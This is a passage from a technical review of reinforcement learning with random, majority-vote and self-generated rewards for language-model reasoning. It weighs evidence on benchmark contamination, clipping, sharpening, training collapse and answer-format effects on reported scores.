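A model can sometimes guess the end of a question it hasn't seen, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500 needs a comparison. Llama completed 3.8% of the same problems, which gives a rough baseline, and Qwen's rate on LiveMathBench's recent problems was also far below 54.6%. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

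When given only 60% of each problem, the model also stated the correct answer for 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with the complete problems, probably because Wu and colleagues left out the official chat template, which sharply lowers this model's score when it is used. They attribute much of the model's apparent gain on MATH-500 to recovery from that drop.

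A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen a problem than a high rate is that it has. The model may have read a translation or paraphrase, or remember a solution without remembering the exact wording of the question. Qwen completed almost none of the problems in MinervaMath, yet Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that MinervaMath was one of the two benchmarks on which uninformative rewards changed its score most. Either the completion test missed the contamination, or a large gain can occur without contamination.

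Results on the newer competition, AIME 2025, fit the contamination account better. Its questions appeared after the training data of all the models in *Spurious Rewards*. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, the test has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, so the difference from the 10-point gains on AIME 2024 is only a few questions.

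### Problems made to be free of leaks

To rule out leaks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. The problems combine whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program generated 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have memorised their answers.

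Many answers are long decimals, which a model seldom matches exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore used a reward that gives credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the correct answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, the absolute error is 0.4 and the relative error is 0.002, so the reward is 0.799. If the model gives 300, the absolute error is far above 1 and the relative error is 0.5, so the reward is 0.25.

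Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems.

| Reward during training | Result on the unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Correct | Steady gains, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the base model |
| Random | Unstable, with at most small gains on 5 steps that faded on 10 |
| Matching a wrong majority answer | Little or no reliable gain, fading in the same way |
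| Inverted, so that worse answers earn more | Rapid collapse |

After training with the correct reward, the model outscored the best of 16 attempts by its earlier version, so the training did more than make it give its best existing answer more often. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards but never passed the best-of-16 score. With random or wrong rewards, it fell below its starting level.

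Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains. If the model's mathematical strength were the reason, they argue, random rewards should also have helped on fresh problems. The experiment is good evidence that random rewards do not generally teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about what caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 has worded problems with short exact answers, while RandomCalculation requires long chains of calculation and gives partial credit. A model can improve on MATH-500 by formatting its answers better or relying on a method it already uses often, but have no such easy way to improve on RandomCalculation. A closer comparison would use newly written problems in the style of MATH-500.

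### Clipping

Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that keeps one round of updates from changing the model too much. Once a token's probability is more than a set limit (usually 20%) above or below its value at the start of the round, clipping cancels any reward that would push it further away but keeps rewards that would push it back.

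With random rewards, the pushes on a token's probability inside the clipping limits cancel out on average, so only the pushes back from outside the limits have a lasting effect. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping can push it back from either side. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping can only push it up. Over many rounds, tokens that were already likely become more likely, even though the rewards contain no information.

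Clipping would amplify any strong habit, so it fits both the Python explanation and contamination. Wu and colleagues combine clipping with contamination. They found that Qwen tends to give its correct MATH-500 answers a high probability, while on 10-step RandomCalculation problems the probabilities are typically near 0.5.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways. None of these runs showed the rise in code reasoning or a dependable gain in accuracy over about 650 steps, although repeats with other random seeds sometimes did well by chance. In the original abstract, they left the mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract, from February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and describe large gains from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

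In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500, and with clipping it sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation compares sizes but ignores direction, so it is not decisive. Under random rewards, the large part points a different way each time and mostly cancels out, while a small push that always favours the same tokens adds up. The unclipped runs are the better objection, because a model that improves without clipping did not need it. Both teams found that results varied widely between runs without clipping, so they disagree mainly about how often such runs succeed. Settling that would take many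 more repeats.

Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers consistently became more predictable during training with clipping and more varied without it. Accuracy could rise in either case, so greater confidence alone does not explain the gains.

### A circuit for memorised answers

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had many MATH-500 answers stored, its score of only 49.4% is puzzling, and so is its improvement after training with wrong rewards. In January 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed that this training switches the model from working out answers to retrieving stored ones.

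The first measurement was of perplexity, which is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability. While Qwen trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. For Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

Next, Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and counted how many correct answers this restored. Copying restored many correct answers up to layers 18–20, but far fewer at layer 21. They infer that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to the result. They could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening selected neurons in this region, and they report that this left its general reasoning intact.

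The intervention shows that these neurons matter for the gain. It is less certain that they hold memorised answers, because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that improved because of better formatting or a switch to Python would also count as leaked. The comparison with Llama doesn't rule out this explanation, since Llama gained little and had no comparable improvement to locate.

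On LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean control, scores rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain a gain on a clean test, so this one probably came from format or from skills the model already had.

Yan and colleagues also found signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, and Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the Qwen3 series. These findings matter for recent self-training studies because many of them use Qwen3 models and report mathematics scores alongside the expert-written tests.

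### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. A Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% on MATH-500. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models improved early in training.

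They conclude that the effect extends beyond contaminated models. But they state that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so memorised answers may explain its improvement.

Their mathematical argument concerns how much useful signal a random reward destroys. If c of the G answers to a question are correct, the expected loss is

c × (G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 3 when four are correct, 4 when eight are, and 3 again when twelve are, so more accurate models lose less only once they are right over half the time. The loss also equals the whole signal that a perfect reward would have given to the correct answers. Random rewards therefore remove all of that signal on average, and a strong model loses less only because a perfect reward would have given it less. The formula may help to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it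 does not explain why their scores rise.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) tested the role of the starting model more directly. They used synthetic arithmetic word problems and checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training. Two checkpoints learned from identical answers with identical random rewards. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on selected, higher-quality text.

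| Source of the answers | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from each set of answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many wrong answers are rewarded by chance, but that number was the same for both checkpoints. The model's state must therefore matter in some other way.

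Accuracy is a poor indicator of that state. When each model learned from its own fresh answers, the later checkpoint started at only 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. But across the twelve checkpoints from this second phase, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and only three gained more than 10 points.

In their most revealing experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. After training with random rewards on these prompts, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no score rose above 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. No model can learn arithmetic from random tokens, and the test problems were synthetic,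 so the improvement must have come from better use of an existing ability. Mao and colleagues accept that the models may simply have become more reliable at producing answers.

They propose using random-reward training to probe what further training could bring out of a model without telling it which answers are right. This makes the placebo informative in its own right, but it is hard to run because results vary between runs. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. If half of all control runs succeed, a single control has an even chance of showing little effect, which could lead the researcher to wrongly credit the self-generated reward with a model's improvement. With four control runs, the chance that all of them miss the effect is about 6%.

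No single explanation covers all these results. Memorised answers very probably contributed to the gains on MATH-500, but they cannot explain the gains on synthetic problems. Clipping can strengthen a model's habits, but some models improve without it. The most defensible account is that training with uninformative rewards can bring out whatever useful behaviour a particular model already has, which may be recalling answers, writing code or giving a readable answer.

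### From mathematics to the expert-written tests

Most of these experiments concern mathematics. Mao and colleagues added Python programming and questions about invented facts, where a guess is right 25% of the time. Random rewards again produced larger gains at later checkpoints on both, so the effect is not confined to mathematics. But none of these studies reports a random-reward control or a partial-question test on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SuperGPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, so we can only infer how large a placebo effect to expect on them.

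Random rewards could raise scores on these tests substantially, because many of the questions require calculation. If random rewards added 21.4 points in the calculation-heavy subjects that make up 43% of MMLU-Pro, and nothing elsewhere, the total score would rise by 9.2 points. J-Zero, the self-training method with a learned Judge, gained 6.9 points on that test with Qwen3-4B-Base. The true effect of random rewards on that model may be much smaller, since the 21.4-point gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had an unusually useful coding habit and had memorised many MATH-500 problems. Even so, the estimate shows that a gain of 5 or 7 points is small enough for random rewards to produce.

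If answers become easier for the marking program to read, scores could rise in any subject, because the program has to find a letter in the output whether the question is about torque or contract law. A habit of writing code would help only with calculation. Comparing scores across subjects in a random-reward run could therefore help separate the two effects.

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA reuse published material, so their risk of contamination is probably higher than that of Humanity's Last Exam, which uses original questions. However, most of those questions are now public too. Researchers could adapt the partial-question test to all four expert-written benchmarks.

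MMLU-Pro would allow an unusually precise version of this test, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of its wrong options. If a model is given only a question and reproduces the four original options, it may have been trained on MMLU or the exam the question came from. If it also reproduces the added options word for word, it was almost certainly trained on MMLU-Pro. As with MATH-500, the result would need to be compared with those of other models and with results on questions written after the model was trained.

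### What private and new questions add

A private test keeps its questions away from developers, and a new one contains questions written after a model's training data was collected. Either makes it unlikely that a model remembers the exact answers. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam hold back a private set, which allows a useful comparison:

extra gain on public questions = gain on public questions − gain on private questions

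Suppose self-training raises a model's score from 4% to 9% on the public questions and from 4% to 6% on the private ones. The gain is 3 points larger on the public questions, which suggests that the model became better at recalling them. Comparing gains is safer than comparing final scores, because the private questions may be harder. The comparison still needs enough private questions to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance.

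Tests on private questions still need random-reward runs for comparison. Random rewards raised scores even on Mao and colleagues' synthetic problems, where there were no answers to remember. A self-trained model could likewise gain on a private chemistry test because it now ends each answer in the expected form. A convincing experiment would score the self-generated-reward run and several random-reward runs on the same unseen questions. Researchers could also check whether the runs improve on the same questions, as Yan and colleagues did on LiveMathBench. If they do, the self-generated reward probably added little.

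New questions also become less useful over time. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but a model trained a year later may have been trained on every problem and solution. A program can generate new arithmetic problems indefinitely because it can calculate the answers, but someone trained in the subject has to write a question about an unusual reaction mechanism or a disputed point of law and establish the answer. The best protection against models memorising expert answers is therefore to have experts keep writing new questions.

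## Self-generated rewards compared with true answers

A random-reward run estimates how much a model would have gained without any information about correctness, and a true-answer run estimates how much the same model could have gained from the same questions with the correct answers supplied. Majority-vote rewards match true-answer rewards except on questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong, because the vote then rewards the mistake.

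### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it itself scores highest. The idea is that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use reliably. Its highest-scoring response may be better than a typical one, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Training can do that search in advance, so the model gives that response on its first attempt.

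He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this means for a majority-vote reward. They start from a standard training goal, which is to raise the average reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. The best solution has a known form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The term exp(r/β) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r/β, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for every other.

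Suppose β is 1 and the favourite has a probability of 0.6. Multiplying this by 2.718 gives 1.63, while the other answers keep their combined 0.4. Dividing by the total of 2.03 gives the favourite a new probability of 0.80. If each further round starts from the previous result, the probability rises to 0.92 and then 0.97. He and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as long as the favourite stays the same and every update makes it more likely. The formula does not depend on whether the favourite is correct.

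A weak penalty does little to stop this. With β at 0.005, the formula multiplies the favourite's weight by e²⁰⁰. In He and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of that strength delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

Now take an invented test. On 60% of the questions, the correct answer is the model's favourite, with a probability of 0.6. On the other 40%, the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong answer is the favourite. Then

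- pass@1 = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44%;
- pass@16 = 0.6 × (1 − 0.4¹⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁶) = about 99%.

After full sharpening, the model always gives its most probable answer. That answer is correct on 60% of the questions, and repeated attempts don't change it, so both scores are 60%. A true-answer reward instead sets r to 1 for the correct answer, even on questions where that answer started with a probability of 0.2. With β at 1, three rounds raise that probability to 0.40, 0.65 and 0.83.

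| | Base model | Fully trained on majority votes | Fully trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 44% | 60% | 100% |
| pass@16 | 99% | 60% | 100% |

The base model could already solve nearly every question within 16 attempts, so even rewards based on the true answers mostly made occasional successes reliable. Neither reward can reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces.

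Suppose the developers publish only the rise from 44% to 60% on an expert-written test. A reader can conclude that the model's first answer is now right more often. But the score could rise by the same amount even if the model had learned to solve no new questions and had lost the ability to solve 40% of the test's questions in any number of attempts. The base model could have scored about 60% without training by answering each question many times and submitting its most frequent answer. Developers could therefore report the base model's majority-vote score beside the trained model's pass@1.

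Pass@k is harder to use on these tests because most of their questions are multiple-choice. Sixteen random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time on a four-option question and 81% of the time on a ten-option question. Pass@k is more informative on questions that require written answers, which make up about three quarters of Humanity's Last Exam.

More reliable answers help in everyday use because people usually read only one. They benefit when it is right 60% of the time instead of 44%, and the trained model achieves this without generating many answers for a vote. This gain matters less where a program can test each attempt, as with computer code, because several different attempts are then more useful than one consistent answer. Before training, disagreement among a model's answers can alert a user to a doubtful one. Sharpening also removes this warning sign, and the fully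 sharpened model in the example repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

### Measured changes in pass@k

Some self-training causes much less loss than in this example. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a Google study, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained the company's small model Gemma 3 4B on its own judgements of its answers to logic puzzles. After three rounds, pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. The model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve hardly changed.

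Majority voting seems to narrow a model's answers more than training with true answers does. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe fall in pass@k under ordinary test-time reinforcement learning. Rewarding pass@k directly reversed only part of this fall. Under that objective, the standard deviation of answer length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true answers, but shrank to between 400 and 650 with self-generated labels before accuracy fell. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) similarly reports that the number of different answers fell steadily under majority voting but stayed much higher with true answers.

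An analysis in *JURY-RL* (2026) shows how the usual update formula can reinforce a wrong majority answer. If 15 of 16 answers agree, the mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so each agreeing answer gets a weight of +0.26 and the dissenting answer gets −3.87. The update therefore discourages the dissenting answer most strongly, even though it may be the only correct one.

Training on true answers can also sharpen a model. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training with checkable rewards raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, but this result is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The two pass@64 scores match solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, so the drop may come from a single problem.

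*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but mainly sharpened a model that had first learned from worked solutions. The proposed explanation is that this model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so it had less left to discover. A fall or standstill in pass@k is therefore not enough to show that the source of the reward is the cause.

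### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems in two runs, one rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote and the other rewarding answers that matched the true answer. Early on, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three competition tests. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the majority votes matched the true answers less and less often.

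They then varied four training settings for each of five self-generated rewards. Nearly all the runs eventually declined, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Using more answers per question in the vote made the model collapse sooner, although it measures the model's preferences more reliably. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass with eight or fewer.

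The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Every extra token makes the product smaller, so the model learned to give very short answers. Two others favour low average uncertainty, which a model can achieve by repeating predictable text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one.

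Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Three repeats of the 32-problem and 512-problem runs gave the same results. He and colleagues think that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else, whereas hundreds of problems force a broader change. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also treats collapse as an effect of many problems acting together, and derives a threshold for training set size.

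Training directly on the 40 problems of one competition was also stable, so test-time training may be one of the safer uses of a majority vote. These results are hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' stronger claim that collapse is inevitable. Their small-data runs did not collapse in the training time allowed, and self-certainty stayed stable in several settings, though it improved the model little. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that self-generated rewards tend to fail in long training on large sets of mathematics problems.

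### Effects across questions

The sharpening formula treats every question separately. To test whether models behave that way, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token, changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

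Training on one problem could still help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. It then correctly answered two other problems it had previously got wrong. These were the two that had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so it probably needed little help to solve them. In a further run on 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet scores on two competition tests rose. Random and deliberately wrong rewards have produced similar gains, so this improvement need not have come from information in the votes.

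Pure sharpening should not raise a model's score above the base model's majority-vote score, but test-time reinforcement learning has done so, which is a stronger challenge to the formula. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the majority vote over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%. After test-time reinforcement learning on those problems, the model's single answers scored 68.1%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. He and colleagues conclude that this training improves ability, which is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion that such rewards only amplify existing preferences.

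The larger gain amounts to about five problems, and it may reflect better recall, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen part of the test during pretraining. It is still good evidence that training on many questions can change which answer a model favours.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a reason why a wrong label does little harm to the model's output on its own question. Each update adds together the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to parameters that the model uses for all of them. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels do harm when many of them push the model in the same direction.

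If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the shared effect of correct labels grows roughly in proportion to that number. Going from 64 questions to 256 doubles the summed error and can nearly quadruple the effect of correct labels. The experimental results are consistent with this account. In one batch, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 76 questions, but a small step along the majority-vote update would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Reversing 30% of true-answer rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it.

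This agreement holds for single updates, but over a whole run, training on true answers still gave better final results on new problems, and majority voting mainly made single answers more consistent. The training problems were all mathematics, where mistakes are often specific to one problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that majority voting will fail where errors come from widely held misconceptions. That could well apply to medicine or law, where one mistaken belief can produce wrong answers to dozens of questions, so a good result in mathematics is weak support for using majority voting in those subjects.

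### Google's comparison on logic puzzles

Qi and colleagues measured the gap between self-generated and true labels more directly, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Ben is a knight. A program generates the puzzles with their solutions, and each extra person makes them harder.

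The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the main setting, an answer counted as good if at least 60% of the judgements were favourable, counted as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable, and was discarded otherwise. Training then made the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. For the true-label runs, a program compared each answer with the solution. All the tests used puzzles with two to eight people.

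| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Self-generated labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, two or three people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| The same, then a round with four or five people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Letting the model revise its answers after criticism gave 42.2%, and three rounds on the easier puzzles gave 44.1%. Qi and colleagues describe a gap of about 8 to 13 points between self-training and training on true labels, but the upper end compares one round of self-training with two rounds on true labels. When both methods get the same number of rounds, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. In both cases, training on self-generated labels produced 62% of the gain from training on true ones.

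The order of the labels made a large difference. Training with self-generated labels on the easier puzzles and then true labels on the harder ones gave 53.3%, the same as true labels throughout. Starting with true labels and then switching to self-generated ones gave at most 48.0%, hardly better than one round of true labels alone. If this holds elsewhere, human answers are most valuable on hard questions, where they are also most expensive to get.

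Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the true-label result. It rose from 47.5% to 52.8% by revising its own answers, which is 87% of the gain from one round with true labels (53.6%). But the self-trained model received several turns of criticism, while the true-label model received a single round of plain grading. Two rounds of true labels took the 4B model well beyond its one-round score, so the 12B model might also have gone higher with a second round.

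Size alone does not explain Gemma 3 4B's better result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has more parameters, rose from 17.3% to only 19.4% with its own labels, compared with 30.6% with true labels. Gemma 3 1B gained at most 0.6 points with its own labels, compared with 4.7 with true labels.

The models' ability to judge answers may explain part of this. In a balanced sample of 100 answers, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and rejected 29 of the 50 wrong ones, an accuracy of 55%. The 1B model accepted only 16 of the correct ones, which left it with few good examples to learn from. Surprisingly, labels this close to chance raised the 4B model's score by nearly 10 points. Training the 4B model with random rewards on the same puzzles would help show how much of that gain came from the content of its judgements.

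Gains on other reasoning tests were smaller. Qi and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 examples from a collection of mathematics and science questions, many of which have no answer that can be checked automatically.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| Hardest level of MATH | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
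| TabMWP, word problems with tables | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

Doubling the training set to 40,000 examples brought little improvement and slightly lowered two of Gemma's scores. The training questions had no fixed answers, so there was no run with true labels for comparison. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell sound open-ended solutions from plausible but flawed ones. Many questions outside mathematics are also open-ended, so these modest results are more relevant to expert subjects than the large gains on puzzles.

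### Weak starting models

Self-generated labels can be useless when the base model rarely finds a correct answer. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen base models in the same set-up. Their GPQA results are a rare comparison of self-generated rewards with rewards based on true answers on an expert-written test.

| Parameters | MATH-500: base | Majority vote | True answers | GPQA: base | Majority vote | True answers |
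|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 28.8 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 17.2 | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 37.9 |

The smallest model often produced no correct answer in its early attempts, so its votes rewarded mistakes until it collapsed. Its final GPQA score was 7.6%. Choosing options at random would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from below the guessing level to near it, which is not evidence that it learned any science.

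The 7-billion-parameter model did as well on MATH-500 when rewarded by majority vote as when rewarded by true answers, but scored 6.6 points lower on GPQA. This would be expected if majority votes work best on material close to what a model practises. But the GPQA scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198, so the gap is 13 questions, or less than one and a half standard errors.

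Roy and colleagues had more success when they ordered the training problems from easy to hard and ignored questions on which no two answers agreed. The smallest model then reached 32.8% on MATH-500, but its GPQA score still fell to 22.7%.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) found that the starting model mattered just as much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the outset under all five self-generated rewards, but even true answers raised its average on six mathematics tests only from 24.9% to 26.4%. On Qwen3-8B, the most successful reward, which penalised long answers, raised the average from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% achieved with true answers.

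An answer's length is a poor guide to whether it is right, so the penalty is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that something other than ability was limiting its score, perhaps that many of its answers ran past the length limit. Pass@10 also rose, from 58.3% to 73.8%. Pass@k can therefore increase because training removes an obstacle to answering, without any new ability. Zhang and colleagues also stopped each successful run at its best validation score, so they used true answers to choose the checkpoint.

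To predict which models can benefit, He and colleagues propose training on majority votes until fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from true answers, and counting the steps this takes. Across seven models, those that took more steps also gained more from training on true answers, and the test needed less than a fifth of the tokens of full training runs. Seven models from three families are too few to tell whether this pattern reflects differences between families.

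He and colleagues found that larger models often collapsed sooner. For example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable much longer than the 4B version. Qi and colleagues found that the larger Gemma models benefited more, but their training lasted at most three rounds and filtered out doubtful labels, whereas He and colleagues trained continuously. A larger model may gain more at first and still fail earlier if training continues.

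### Rewards checked outside the model

He and colleagues distinguish between rewards that come only from the model and those that depend on something outside it. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof. For an integral, a program can evaluate the proposed answer at several points, which is much easier than finding the answer. A model's output can also be checked against a document, when the model predicts the next passage or answers a question whose answer appears in the text.

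An outside check can reward a correct answer even when most of the model's answers are wrong. On the invented test above, the check would act like the true-answer reward and raise the probabilities that began at 0.2. Its standard also stays fixed as the model changes, whereas a vote shifts with the model's answers, even when they become wrong. *JURY-RL* combines the two by using votes to select a candidate answer and a proof check to determine whether it earns the reward.

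Evidence that such rewards add ability is promising but limited. The best evidence is Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which answers from a program raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above its earlier best-of-16 score but did not do the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

He and colleagues' own experiment is less helpful on this point. They used a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With the right prompt, self-checking worked much better than a confidence reward, and an instruction-trained model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. But the same model produced and judged the answers. A program could have checked the arithmetic, but the self-checking runs used it only to measure progress. The result shows that judging can be easier than solving, but not what an independent check would add.

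Comparisons with Absolute Zero, which gets its rewards from a Python interpreter, are also hard to interpret. In Qi and colleagues' tests, an Absolute Zero model scored 84.0% on GSM8K and 5.1% on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, well below their self-trained Qwen model on both. They warn that the comparison is not controlled, because Absolute Zero started from a base model and their model started from one already trained to follow instructions.

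Programs can check only a small part of what expert-written tests cover. A code interpreter can't check whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms or whether a contract is valid. Documents cover more of these subjects, which may explain why SPICE scores higher than R-Zero on SuperGPQA. But training then depends on knowledge that people wrote down, even if nobody labels the training questions.

A fair test of the difference would train two copies of one base model on the same document-based questions, rewarding one for matching the documents' answers and the other for matching the majority vote. Researchers could then test both copies on new questions that require the documents' facts and that the base model failed to answer in many attempts. These questions would need written answers because repeated guessing would eventually solve almost any multiple-choice question.

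## Reanalysis of reported gains: answer format, baselines and sampling error

A marking program can credit an answer only if it can find one in the model's reply. A score therefore depends on two quantities:

score = share of replies with a readable answer × accuracy among those replies

Suppose a base model gives a readable answer in 80% of its replies and 65% of those answers are correct, so it scores 52%. If self-training raises the readable share to 97% and the readable answers are still 65% correct, the score rises to 63%. That 11-point gain is larger than any of the self-training methods achieved on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. On MMLU-Pro, the gain would be about 9 points, because the scoring program picks an option at random when it finds no answer.

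*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) reports a similar real case from a pilot that gave 500 MMLU questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to a version trained on mathematics with rewards based on the true answers. The share of responses with a readable answer rose from 54.8% to 75.8%, while accuracy among those answers barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. The score rose by 12.4 points, nearly all of it because the trained model stated an answer more often.

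### Prompts, length limits and extraction

The prompt affects the share of readable answers because a base model has learned to continue text and may not follow an instruction about where to put its answer. Format also affects the scores of trained models, and the effect varies by model. *R³L* (2026) compares two formats without any further training. One puts the answer between tags, and the other uses `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. With the tags, the Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower on school word problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored about the same, and Qwen3-4B scored higher on several tests.

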